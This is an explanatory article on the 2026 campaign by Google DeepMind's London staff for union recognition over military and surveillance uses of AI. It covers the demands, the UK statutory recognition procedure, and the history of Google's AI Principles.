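# The demands of the Google DeepMind UK union campaign on weapons and surveillance

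## The campaign and the letter of May 2026

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, is based in London and develops the Gemini models. On 5 May 2026 staff there asked Google to recognise two trade unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite the Union, as their joint representatives. The organisers say success would make DeepMind the first frontier AI lab (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) with a recognised union. The staff behind the request are mainly concerned with how Google's AI is used, rather than with pay. They want Google to end its use by Israel and the US military and to restore an abandoned promise not to build weapons or surveillance tools. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds.

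The CWU mainly represents postal and telecoms workers. Its DeepMind members belong to its technology industry branch, United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW). Unite is one of Britain's largest unions and has members in most industries. Most employees who have spoken to reporters about the campaign have done so anonymously, so John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for tech workers, has done most of the public speaking for it.

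Anyone who works in the UK may join a union without their employer's consent, but membership alone does not oblige the employer to negotiate. That obligation comes with recognition, which an employer can grant voluntarily or a public body, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), can impose. In collective bargaining, a recognised union negotiates for a defined group of workers, the bargaining unit, and the terms it agrees apply to everyone in the group, including people who never joined.

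Staff at Google's parent company, Alphabet, formed the Alphabet Workers Union in the United States in 2021. Alphabet has never recognised it for bargaining, although the union has occasionally won improvements for contractors and temporary workers, according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* (2026). In Britain, neither Google DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union when the letter arrived, a DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

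### How the organising began

DeepMind employees were protesting against military work before the union drive began. In May 2024 nearly 200 of them signed a letter urging the company to drop its contracts with military organisations. They argued that such work contradicted the AI Principles, ethical rules that Google published in 2018 after employees revolted over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. The signatories met managers, who reportedly turned them down, according to The JC's *Hundreds of Google DeepMind employees trying to obstruct technology deals with Israel* (2025).

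The 2024 letter appealed to a written rule in the Principles, a list of applications Google would not pursue, which included weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Google deleted that list in February 2025. A DeepMind employee, writing anonymously in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, traces much of the interest in organising to this change. The employee says Google made it without consulting DeepMind's safety and responsibility team, and then ignored a petition against it from several hundred staff. This is one organiser's partisan account, but the timing fits what reporters found soon afterwards.

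In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 London staff had been trying to join the CWU in recent weeks. According to the Reuters summary by Christy (2025), *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise and challenge deals with Israel links*, they wanted to challenge the sale of Google's AI to defence groups with ties to the Israeli government. Much of the unease concerned Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon had signed with that government in 2021. The staff had limited information at this point. One engineer told the Financial Times that colleagues were "putting two and two together" in concluding that the Israeli military was using their technology in Gaza. The JC also relayed that five employees had recently resigned, citing the Israeli contract and the changed Principles.

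DeepMind staff turned to a union because petitions, the usual method of protest at Google, had stopped working. In 2018 thousands of employees signed one against Project Maven, several resigned, and Google gave up the contract. The appeals of 2024 and 2025 changed nothing, and neither did an open letter of April 2026, in which more than 600 employees from across Google urged its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Current and former employees told Fortune that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. A DeepMind researcher whom Nolan quotes hoped that a union would restore it by giving staff a role in ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or even a seat on Alphabet's board. The same researcher doubted that employees had ever held direct power over such decisions, and thought protest had worked by making a controversial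 project more trouble than it was worth.

Union recruitment had been under way for a year when Google signed the Pentagon agreement, the April 2026 deal that lets the US Department of Defense use Google's AI on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The members had probably already voted by then. The union bid was therefore not simply a response to the deal, as several news reports present it. Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*, for example, places the decision to unionise after the deal. Events in the spring of 2026 do seem to have made the campaign more urgent. One DeepMind worker told the Guardian that the US war in Iran, together with the Trump administration's quarrel with the rival lab Anthropic over limits on military use, suggested that the Pentagon was "not a responsible partner".

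### What the members voted on

The most widely reported figure on 5 May was 98%. Fortune and several other outlets reported in headlines that DeepMind workers had voted to unionise. Google replied that "there has been no vote to unionise", so readers could reasonably have thought that one side was lying.

Both statements can be true because they concern different groups of voters. The 98% is the share in favour in a vote of CWU members at DeepMind, while Google was referring to a vote of the whole workforce. In Fortune's updated story, Nolan gives the 98% figure and clarifies that general employees at DeepMind had not voted.

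The members also voted on a narrower question than the headlines suggest. Two weeks later, the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) described the vote as one "to seek voluntary recognition". By that wording, the members were authorising a request for recognition. The union expected a larger vote to follow. Its release forecast "a formal ballot of staff in the coming months", and the employee writing in ZNetwork on the day of the letter also mentioned a future ballot. That ballot had still not taken place at the start of December 2026, according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*.

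The 98% vote is good evidence that the members agreed with one another, but very weak evidence of what other staff thought. The CWU gave no turnout or membership total with it, so nobody outside the campaign can tell how much support it represents. Middle East Eye's *Google DeepMind staff unionise over Israel and US military ties* reports that "hundreds" of workers voted, but gives no source for the number. The CWU has said that unprecedented numbers joined in the months before the vote. The only specific figure is about 300, from April 2025, and it counts people who were seeking to join. If all 300 had joined and voted, 98% would be 294 people, or a little under a third of a workforce of 1,000. The true figure could be well above or below that.

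The date of the vote is also uncertain. Unnamed employees told the Guardian that it took place in April, while the press was reporting that a Pentagon deal was on its way, and Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal* repeats this. Carroll (2026), in *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise*, also gives April. The CWU's release of 20 May says members voted "earlier this month". April is more likely, because the union announced the result on Tuesday 5 May, and a vote held wholly in May would have had to fit into one Friday and a bank holiday weekend. Voting may have opened in April and closed in May, or whoever wrote the release may have been thinking of the letter.

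### The letter

The letter went to Debbie Weinstein, a senior Google executive. Some reporters say it came from the workers, and others say it came from the unions. Google's spokesperson said it was from Unite and the CWU, and the published sentences are in the voice of a union official.

In it the unions asked Google to recognise them jointly. They gave management ten working days either to agree or to take some other step, such as accepting mediated negotiations. Failing that, they warned, they would turn to the CAC, which has the power to force the company to bargain. Chadfield closed on a milder note, which Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* quotes: "I hope that recourse to the statutory procedure will not prove necessary." The unions looked forward, Chadfield added, to working with Google "in a spirit of co-operation". (Google declined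 voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks, and on 12 November the unions applied to the CAC.)

The request concerned staff attached to the London office, but sources differ on how many there are. Fortune reports around 1,000, Computer Weekly at least 1,000, and the CWU over 1,000. Among later reports, Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED on the November application, gives roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200. The difference of 200 matters because the number of supporters is unknown and the size of the group determines how many make a majority.

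The CWU shared the letter with journalists on the day, but the full text does not appear to be public, so it helps to separate three things that press coverage tends to conflate.

The published details of the letter are almost all procedural: the two unions, the deadline, the threat to go to the CAC and Chadfield's polite remarks. The list of demands comes from other sources, chiefly a much angrier statement that the CWU gave the press the same day. In it, Chadfield argued that staff who organised were well placed to demand that Google "stop circling the ethical drain of military-industrial contracts", and an unnamed DeepMind employee alleged that the company's models were "aiding Israel's genocide of Palestinians". Some of the outlets that carried the statement also use the word genocide in their own voice; Israel rejects the charge. The employee acknowledged the DeepMind leadership's position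 that the work served only administrative purposes, but said it still made the killing "cheaper, faster and more efficient". The CWU also told the press that DeepMind staff around the world were considering protests and "research strikes", in which they would withhold work on core products such as Gemini.

The remaining source is interviews by WIRED and the Guardian with employees who would not give their names. The employees described their reasons for joining and things the union might ask for, which are less definite than a list of demands.

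As far as the published details show, the only question Google had to answer within ten working days was whether it would recognise the unions. Agreeing would have given management a negotiating partner without conceding anything on Israel, the Pentagon or weapons. Dave Ward, the CWU's general secretary, described the request in similarly modest terms, telling Truthout he hoped Google's leaders would see voluntary recognition as "a positive step for employees".

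### The demands as different outlets reported them

No single authoritative list of the demands has circulated. The CWU's press statement contains one version, which AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) and Morning Star's *Google DeepMind workers launch union recognition bid* both quote directly. UTAW posted another list, which Gizmodo summarised. The Verge's *Google DeepMind workers are unionizing over AI military contracts* (Weatherbed, 2026) quotes phrases that match neither exactly. One of them is in the first person ("our roles"), so Weatherbed was presumably working from a text that employees wrote, perhaps the UTAW list. The table compares these versions with what employees told WIRED. A dash means that the outlet did not mention the demand, though the underlying document may have contained it.

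| Subject | CWU press statement, in AFP and Morning Star | UTAW list, in Gizmodo | The Verge, by Weatherbed | WIRED interviews, in Tech Newsday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military customers | "an end to use of Google AI by Israel and the US military" | – | The purpose of the drive, though not an item on the list | Possible commitments on military relationships, including contracts connected to the Israeli military |
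| Weapons and surveillance | "restoring a scrapped commitment not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools" | No weapons or AI meant to harm people; no surveillance technology that could violate human rights | A clear commitment against weapons, technologies or contracts that harm or surveil people | The lost pledge, as a reason for organising |
| Ethics oversight | "an independent ethics oversight body" | Stronger AI principles | – | – |
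| Refusing work | "the individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds" | A right to abstain from work against one's ethical or moral beliefs | A right to abstain from projects that violate "personal moral or ethical standards" | – |
| Jobs | – | – | Negotiation over uses of AI that "materially affect our roles, workloads, or job security" | Safeguards on layoffs driven by automation |
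| Openness | – | Stronger protection for whistleblowers | – | More transparency about how Google deploys its AI |

Some of the differences are probably just paraphrase. Others would change what Google had to do.

In the first row, the CWU refers to the US military but simply to "Israel", while Nolan, reporting the same statement, writes "the Israeli military". Project Nimbus is a contract with the Israeli government, so under the CWU's wording civilian ministries would lose access to Google's AI along with the armed forces, rather than the armed forces alone as in Nolan's version. The statement doesn't show whether the union chose the broader word on purpose.

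The demand on surveillance has a similar problem. The CWU's version would rule out all surveillance tools, while UTAW's would rule out only those that could violate human rights. According to Nolan, staff want the old commitment restored in a form that covers surveillance violating "internationally accepted norms". Software that helps a police force search its own camera footage under a warrant is plainly a surveillance tool, but lawyers could dispute for a long time whether it violates human rights or accepted norms. Google would therefore have a case for selling it under UTAW's wording or the one Nolan reports, but not under the CWU's.

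The Verge's version is broader in another way, because it covers contracts as well as technologies. This matters for a general-purpose model like Gemini, because Google can truthfully say that it is not a weapon and was not built as one, and still sell an army access to it. Such a sale might break a promise not to sign contracts that harm people, even if it would not clearly break a promise not to make weapons.

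Of the campaign's demands, the right to refuse work varies least between versions. Every version that includes it leaves the decision to the individual's conscience, without requiring a committee or manager to agree. The employee in ZNetwork likewise describes it as an ability to step away from work that violates members' "personal morals".

Oddly, the demands that the CWU gave the press don't mention jobs, an everyday subject of union bargaining. The Verge and WIRED both reported concerns about automation, and the ZNetwork article lists assurances over "automation-led redundancies" among the things UTAW would negotiate. The union evidently wanted to emphasize the moral case.

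The emphasis had shifted again by 20 May. In a press release that day, the Communication Workers Union repeated the demands for an ethics body and a right of moral refusal, and traced the drive to the abandoned commitments on weapons and surveillance. Its account of what it was about to discuss with management did not mention Israel or the US military, the subject of the demand that had led the coverage on 5 May. One press release is weak evidence that the union had softened its position, and organisers kept objecting to military contracts through the autumn.

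In a remark to WIRED that Tech Newsday reproduces, Chadfield summed up the drive as "holding Google to its own ethical standards on AI", including how the company makes money from the technology and whom it works with. This is a shrewd campaigning line because it asks Google only to keep its word. It also seems to reflect how many staff feel. An employee told WIRED that a lot of people at DeepMind had "bought into" its slogan about building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, and the ZNetwork author quotes the same slogan as the reason many took the job.

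Taken literally, though, the remark fits some of the demands better than others. The campaign's standard on weapons and surveillance was Google's own until the company withdrew it in February 2025. Even that standard ruled out certain applications rather than particular customers, so the demand that Israel and the US military stop using Google's AI for any purpose, including administrative work, goes beyond anything Google promised.

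## Recognition of a union at Google DeepMind

Schedule A1 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 sets out how the CAC can impose recognition on an unwilling employer. The procedure is slow because the two sides get time to reach their own agreement at almost every stage. Seven months after the letter of 5 May, the DeepMind case had not reached a ballot.

The unions' letter was well timed, because the Employment Rights Act 2025 had made recognition easier to win. The Act's most important changes to the recognition procedure took effect on 6 April 2026, a month before the letter.

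### Google's refusal and the talks

The procedure starts with a written request that identifies the workers the union wants to represent. The employer has ten working days to answer. If it refuses outright or doesn't answer, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) straight away. If it refuses but says it is willing to negotiate, the two sides have another 20 working days for talks and can agree to extend that period.

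Google answered on 19 May, the tenth working day. It declined voluntary recognition but offered to negotiate through the Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service (Acas), a public body that helps employers and unions settle disputes. A spokesperson quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) called this "a standard next step". The step was standard, but it also gave the company more time. An outright refusal would have let the unions go to the CAC at once, and the offer of talks delayed that, as Reuters reported in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

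The unions had little choice but to accept the offer, because under Schedule A1 a union cannot take its recognition request to the CAC if it rejects an employer's prompt proposal to involve Acas or fails to respond within ten working days. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) publicly welcomed the offer and described the coming talks as "an historic first".

Without an extension, the 20 working days would have run out on 17 June. The two sides met on 1 July, so they had either agreed to extend the period or carried on talking without an extension. The unions thought the meeting went badly and complained that senior managers had stayed away. Staff also wrote a letter alleging intimidation. DeepMind denied that the talks had stalled.

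In November, John Chadfield of the CWU was still making the complaint about senior managers. He told WIRED, in remarks that Bot Mutiny reproduces, that management had "refused to come to the table" and had left the matter to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Large companies usually send such staff to recognition talks, so their presence isn't evidence of bad faith. But the employees had organised over military contracts and the uses of AI, and human resources staff are very unlikely to have had the authority to discuss either.

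Google gives a different account. Its spokesperson Tom Hewett told WIRED that the company respects employees' right to make an informed decision about joining a union. He said Google had consistently listened to "both those seeking to unionize and those opposed", had acted in good faith from the start, and had communicated openly with staff and the unions throughout. Google also said it would keep taking part constructively in the process.

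Google's reference to staff who oppose the union is important because almost everything else on the public record comes from the union's supporters. Some opposition is likely in any workplace of this size. But Google has not said how many people have objected or why, so its statement is no better a guide to staff opinion than the 98% vote of union members in the spring.

Employees who support the union told Steinhorn that DeepMind had first tried to discourage colleagues from supporting it by arguing that unions were undemocratic, and had later relied on a legal argument about which subjects a union may negotiate. But they also described managers as "timid" and reluctant to push too hard. Steinhorn partly attributes this reluctance to the bad publicity that followed the resignation of Sofia Liguori, a researcher who objected to the company's military work.

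### The application to the CAC

The CWU and Unite applied jointly to the CAC on 12 November. That day the organisers emailed all of DeepMind's UK staff to say they wanted collective bargaining and "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". They urged colleagues to vote in a ballot they expected in the coming months.

UTAW's announcement that the government would facilitate a ballot was premature. The CAC is a public body, but ministers do not direct it, and an application is only a request to open a case. The CAC must first decide whether to accept the application, and only later whether a ballot should take place.

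The employer gets five working days to challenge an application, and the CAC aims to respond within ten. A three-person panel decides, made up of a chair, a member with experience of representing employers and another with experience of representing workers. The government's guidance to employers, *When the union applies for statutory recognition*, lists what the panel looks for. The union must hold a certificate showing that it is independent of the employer, and must have sent the employer a copy of its application. No other union may already have recognition for any of the same workers, with limited exceptions. At least 10% of the workers in the proposed bargaining unit must be union members.

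The 10% threshold means 100 members in a unit of 1,000 people and 120 in a unit of 1,200. The unions' membership is unknown, but if half of the roughly 300 staff who were trying to join the CWU in spring 2025 did so and stayed, the unions should meet the threshold.

Unite and the CWU could apply for recognition at DeepMind without collecting signatures. Before April 2026, they would also have had to persuade the CAC that a majority of the unit would probably favour recognition, which unions usually did with a petition. The two unions had launched a joint recognition campaign for Google's UK staff under the earlier rules in August 2024, prompted by the mass layoffs of 2023 and by complaints about pay and performance reviews. Unite London Digital & Tech branch's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* asked employees to sign a petition because the unions had "to show the Central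 Arbitration Committee that a majority of workers favour" the bid.

The easier rules clearly apply to the DeepMind case. Section 60 and Schedule 6 of the Employment Rights Act changed the recognition procedure and came into force in stages. In January 2026 a minister signed the *Employment Rights Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1 and Transitional and Saving Provisions)* (2026) regulations, which brought into force only the powers to write codes of practice on recognition. The main changes took effect on 6 April. That day, in the notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), the CAC introduced new forms for applications submitted from then on and explained that unions no longer had to show likely majority support. The letter of 5 May and the application of 12 November both came after that date.

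It is less certain whether some later changes apply. The Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) lists several that were due to take effect "later in 2026". One fixes the size of the bargaining unit on the date the CAC receives the application. Thompsons' *Trade Union Recognition*, a guide from a law firm that acts for unions, says this is meant to stop employers from diluting support by recruiting, since people hired after that date could not vote in the ballot or count towards the size of the unit. Another lets union officials into the workplace as soon as the CAC accepts an application, instead of at the ballot stage as before. Both would help the unions at DeepMind, but neither is essential to their case.

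The 10% threshold might also fall. Thompsons notes that ministers can now cut it to as little as 2%, though it was still 10% when the CAC decided a case at the end of July.

Google could also object that Unite and the CWU are unlikely to co-operate with each other, in which case the CAC would not admit their joint application. The form on which an employer replies, *CAC Part 1 Employer Response* (2026), provides for this objection. It would be difficult to make here because the two unions have campaigned together at Google since 2024.

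The other objection would be that the unions have applied before. A union that has had an application accepted cannot apply again for substantially the same group of workers for three years. *CAC Outcome* (2025), which the CAC published in November 2025, concerns a joint application by Unite and the CWU involving Google UK Limited. That application had not led to recognition by May 2026. The bar would apply only if the CAC had accepted it and it covered substantially the same workers. The 2024 campaign was for Google's UK workforce in general, so the bar probably doesn't apply, but Google's lawyers will surely have looked into it.

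#### The membership check

The 10% test may be more interesting for showing how many members the unions have than for whether they pass it. A CAC case manager usually compares two confidential lists, one from the employer naming everyone in the proposed unit and one from the union naming its members. Neither side sees the other's list. This matters at DeepMind because most of the unions' supporters have spoken only anonymously, and the CAC can count them without identifying them to Google.

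A case involving the transport company Arriva shows why an independent count is useful. The transport workers' union RMT told the CAC that it had 13 members in a unit of 35 people. Arriva also put the unit at about 35. When the case manager compared the lists, however, there were 9 members and 19 workers. In its *Acceptance Decision* (2026) the CAC published the resulting membership level, 47.37%, and accepted the application. (Arriva had never answered the union's original request, which had gone into a junk mail folder. That did not hold up the application.)

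If the CAC checks membership at DeepMind in the same way, its decision should contain the first independent figure for the union's support.

The CAC's ten working days to decide on the DeepMind application ended on 26 November, but it can extend the period and often does. It took just over five weeks to accept the Arriva application and a month to accept one concerning the technology company Telent. At that pace, a decision on DeepMind would come in the middle of December. By 5 December, neither a decision nor a ballot date had been reported.

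### Who would be in the bargaining unit

After accepting an application, the CAC asks the employer and the union to agree on the bargaining unit. If they can't, the CAC decides. It gives considerable weight to the union's original proposal. In the year to March 2026, it had to decide the unit in 13 cases and found the union's version appropriate in nine.

The exact unit proposed at DeepMind is not public, and the two recent figures for its size differ. Bot Mutiny gives the size as 1,000 people in "product-focused roles", while Steinhorn gives it as 1,200.

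The figures could be reconciled if about 1,000 of the roughly 1,200 people in the London office do the jobs that the unions want to cover. The others might be managers, or staff in departments such as finance and legal. But Steinhorn gives 1,200 as the size of both the unit and the office, so this is a guess. The office may also have grown since May. It is also unclear whether "product-focused", a puzzling label at a research laboratory, includes scientists with no direct role in Gemini.

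The CAC's *CAC Part 1 Application Form* (2026) requires the bargaining unit in the application to match the one in the original request, unless the employer has agreed to a different one. The application should therefore use whatever definition the unions gave in their letter of 5 May.

The CAC repeats several of its tests whenever the unit changes, so a difference of 200 people could decide the case if membership is low. With 110 members, the unions would have 11% of a unit of 1,000 and would pass the membership test. If Google then persuaded the CAC to widen the unit to 1,200, the same 110 people would make up 9.2%, and the application would fail.

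It did so in the Telent case, where the RMT had asked to represent all non-management employees on a maintenance contract for Transport for London. After the CAC accepted the application, the union and the company agreed on a revised list of job titles, and the case manager checked membership again. The CAC recorded in its *Validity Decision* (2026) that 21 of the 61 workers in the new unit (34.43%) were members and that the case could continue. By then it was 30 July, 12 weeks after the application. If the DeepMind case took as long, it would reach that point in early February 2027, with the ballot still to come.

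A dispute over the bargaining unit can take longer. UTAW has also been seeking recognition for the UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. Talks broke down over management representation, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026), and the CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October, with a decision expected about three weeks later. A similar dispute could easily arise at DeepMind, because senior researchers often direct other people's work without being managers in the usual sense, and the two sides would have to agree which of them belong in the unit.

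For these reasons, reports that a ballot was near should be read with caution. Steinhorn's article of 1 December describes DeepMind staff as "voting on a union soon". The organisers' estimate, "in the coming months", is more realistic. The case could move faster if Google accepted the proposed unit at once, but even then the CAC would have to accept the application and arrange the vote.

### How many votes the unions need

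If more than half the workers in the agreed unit are members, a union can ask the CAC to declare it recognised without a ballot. The CAC may still insist on a ballot, for example if it thinks one would be good for industrial relations or has evidence that many members don't want the union to bargain for them. In the year to March 2026, unions won recognition without a ballot in 16 cases, and the CAC held ballots in 11.

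At DeepMind, recognition without a ballot would require 601 union members in a unit of 1,200. The organisers have been telling colleagues to prepare for a ballot, which suggests they have fewer than that, although they may just be cautious.

To win a ballot, the unions now need only a majority of the votes cast. Until April 2026, they also needed votes in favour from at least 40% of everyone in the unit, so abstentions in effect counted against them. In a unit of 1,200, that meant at least 480 votes in favour, however few people voted.

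If half of the 1,200 vote, the unions need 301 of the 600 votes under the current rule, compared with 480, or 80% of the votes cast, under the older rule. The table gives the figures for this and two other levels of turnout.

| Turnout in a unit of 1,200 | Votes cast | Yes votes needed now | Yes votes needed before 6 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 360 | 181 | 480 (impossible) |
| 50% | 600 | 301 | 480 |
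| 80% | 960 | 481 | 481 |

The change therefore makes no difference when at least 80% of the unit votes, because a majority of the votes is then at least 40% of the unit. It matters more as turnout falls below 80%. Under the older rule, the unions could not have won with turnout below 40%, even if they received every vote. In a unit of 1,000 with 50% turnout, the unions would need 251 votes now and would have needed 400 before.

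The organisers are aiming higher than the law requires. They told Steinhorn that they hoped more than half the office would vote, with most of those voting in favour. The unions would have the same legal rights with 301 votes as with 900, but with 301 Google could point out that three-quarters of the staff had not voted for them. A union that hopes to influence which contracts a company signs will also need more from its members than the legal minimum.

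If the unions win, the CAC declares them recognised, and they must then agree with Google on a method of bargaining, including who attends meetings and how often they are held. The CAC can impose a method if the two sides can't agree, but it did not have to do so in the year to March 2026. The declaration would require Google to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but would not necessarily bring the unions closer to their demands on weapons and surveillance.

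If the unions lost, they could not normally apply again for the same group for three years. The CWU recently lost a bid for recognition at Apple. In May 2025 it applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge, for all permanent staff except managers. More than a year later, in its *Recognition Decision* (2026), the CAC declared that the union was not entitled to recognition.

### The agreement with Prospect

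On 2 November, ten days before the application, Prospect, a union for engineers, scientists and other professionals, announced that it had signed an access agreement with Google. The agreement, which is different from the recognition that the CWU and Unite were seeking, lets Prospect speak to Google's employees across the UK, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. Prospect can recruit at the company's offices, including those at King's Cross in London, according to Stan (2026) in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*.

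Google was responding to another part of the Employment Rights Act, which gives independent unions a right of access to workplaces to recruit and organise. That right took effect at the end of October. Unions could always talk to non-members outside the gates or online, but they had no general legal right to enter workplaces to do so. Telecompaper's *Google signs worker access agreement with UK union Prospect* therefore overstates the change when it describes the right as allowing unions to communicate with non-members for the first time.

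Google has agreed to give Prospect's officials access to its workplace, but the agreement does not make Prospect a recognised union, so Google has no duty to negotiate with them. The agreement also does not block the DeepMind application, because only a recognition agreement with another union could do that.

The agreement might still affect the campaign indirectly. Prospect may recruit some of the same people, and staff who want a union but dislike the CWU's language about Israel and the military could join Prospect instead. If Google voluntarily recognised Prospect for a group that included DeepMind staff, that could block later applications by other unions. There is no sign that Google intends this, and it would be hard to do quietly. For now, the agreement mostly shows that Google will deal with a union when the law gives it a strong reason to.

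### Whether DeepMind would be the first

The organisers claim that DeepMind would be the first frontier AI lab with a recognised union. They hope employees at other labs with British offices, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, will follow their example.

The Alphabet Workers Union is the most obvious other candidate for the title, but it does not qualify. It is part of the Communications Workers of America, which is separate from the British CWU, and it was set up to admit any Alphabet employee or contractor without first winning a vote. American law generally requires a company to bargain with a union only if the union has majority support in a defined group of workers. The Alphabet Workers Union has never had majority support among Alphabet's staff as a whole. In 2023 it won an official election among a small group of YouTube Music contractors by 41 votes to none, but Google refused to bargain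 with them, arguing that their employer was another company, Cognizant.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have recognised unions either. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some Anthropic staff were "getting behind the idea of organizing", which suggests that organising there was at an early stage.

The claim looks weaker if "frontier AI lab" includes any company that trains large AI models. Microsoft trains its own, and in 2023 it recognised a union of video-game testers at its subsidiary ZeniMax, though those workers were not involved in building AI. Naver, the South Korean internet company behind the HyperCLOVA models, is a better counterexample. Its employees formed a union in 2018, and the company has signed collective agreements with it. But Naver's models have not been among the most capable in the world, so it is not a frontier lab in the usual sense.

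Formal staff representation is also more common in some countries than the claim might suggest. French companies with at least 11 employees, including the Paris AI developer Mistral, must normally hold elections for a staff committee, which the employer has to consult on certain decisions. Such a committee can give employees information and a hearing that DeepMind's staff currently have no right to, though it is not a recognised union in the British sense. China is harder to compare because its only lawful unions belong to a federation controlled by the Communist Party.

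The organisers' claim therefore seems correct in the sense they intend. If they win recognition, DeepMind would probably be the first frontier AI company to bargain with an independent union representing the people who build its models.

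## A pledge not to build weapons or surveillance tools

When the campaign asks Google to restore its commitment on weapons and surveillance, it means a list that Google published on 7 June 2018 as part of its AI Principles. The Principles began with seven general objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and protecting privacy. Google then named four kinds of application for which it would not "design or deploy" AI:

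1. Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm. Where Google saw a material risk of harm, it would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits were substantially greater.
2. Weapons, and other technologies with the "principal purpose or implementation" of causing or directly facilitating injury to people.
3. Tools for collecting or using information in surveillance that breaches "internationally accepted norms".
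4. Anything with a purpose contrary to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The item on overall harm let Google weigh an application's benefits against its harms. But Google had promised not to pursue any application that fell under the items on weapons, surveillance or international law, however useful or profitable it might be.

The wording on weapons depends heavily on "principal purpose". A missile's guidance system meets that test because it exists to injure people, but a digital map does not, even if artillery officers use it to aim. The words "or implementation" are harder to interpret because Google did not define them in its post. They presumably cover something with a harmless original purpose that people mainly use to hurt others, such as a commercial image classifier inside a gunsight. "Directly" narrows the pledge further by excluding technology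 such as payroll software, which helps an army to fight only indirectly.

On surveillance, Google ruled out only what violates "internationally accepted norms", and did not say which norms it meant or who would decide. The obvious place to look for such norms is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, but governments that have ratified it disagree widely about what counts as arbitrary.

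Google said in the same post that it would keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, so it never promised to avoid military work altogether. Later accounts often leave this out. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) says the deleted passage "prohibited military use". The DeepMind employee writing in ZNetwork remembers a pledge against developing AI "for military or government surveillance purposes", which does not match the text either.

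### Project Maven and DeepMind's earlier promises

The list was Google's response to the staff revolt over the Pentagon's Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that employees petitioned against the project in April 2018 and that dozens resigned the following month. Google published the Principles in June.

The list might not have ruled out Maven itself. Software that picks out vehicles and people in drone footage injures nobody on its own, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how soon someone fires at what it has found. Staff had ended the Maven contract, but Google could still argue that the list allowed a similar one.

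The promise had some effect at first. In 2018, Google dropped its bid for another contract, worth $10 billion. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in 2026 because of the Pentagon agreement, attributes that decision to the Principles in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), which is both a memoir and an argument against former colleagues.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, four years before it published the Principles, DeepMind's founders reportedly made the sale conditional on a broader promise that Google would never use their technology for military purposes. The contract is not public, and descriptions of it vary. In August 2024 TIME reported that the promise covered surveillance as well as military purposes. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, mentions only military and weapons purposes. When Perrigo told Demis Hassabis, a founder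 of DeepMind and its chief executive, that the promise had been in a signed contract, Hassabis did not dispute it. A TIME profile of Hassabis describes the promise as a contractual clause that disappeared after several corporate restructurings.

If these reports are right, the 2014 condition would have ruled out even administrative work for an army, which the 2018 list allowed. It applied only to DeepMind's technology, but that limit would matter much less today because Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in 2023, and DeepMind now develops Gemini. The demand that the US military stop using Google's AI altogether therefore goes beyond anything Google published, though perhaps not beyond what it once agreed to in private. The campaign can't do much with that private agreement, because it has lapsed and nobody outside the company can read it.

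In 2018 DeepMind and its founders also signed a public pledge on lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge defines these as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, and its signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" their development, manufacture, trade or use. More than 5,000 people have signed, including Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg and Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist.

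This pledge is much narrower in subject than Google's list, because it doesn't cover a missile that a person aims. But the words "support" and "trade" cover more than designing a weapon. A company that knowingly sold software to the maker of an autonomous weapon would find it hard to explain why that was not support.

Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, gave a more recent assurance at a staff meeting in June 2024. When employees asked about that year's staff letter against military contracts, she replied that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, according to notes that TIME reviewed. Eight months later, Google deleted its own promise to that effect.

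### The revision of February 2025

Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced the new Principles on 4 February 2025 in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. Google had removed the whole list of excluded applications and replaced the seven objectives with three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. They called this an update and did not mention weapons or surveillance, so readers had to compare the old and new versions to find out what Google had removed.

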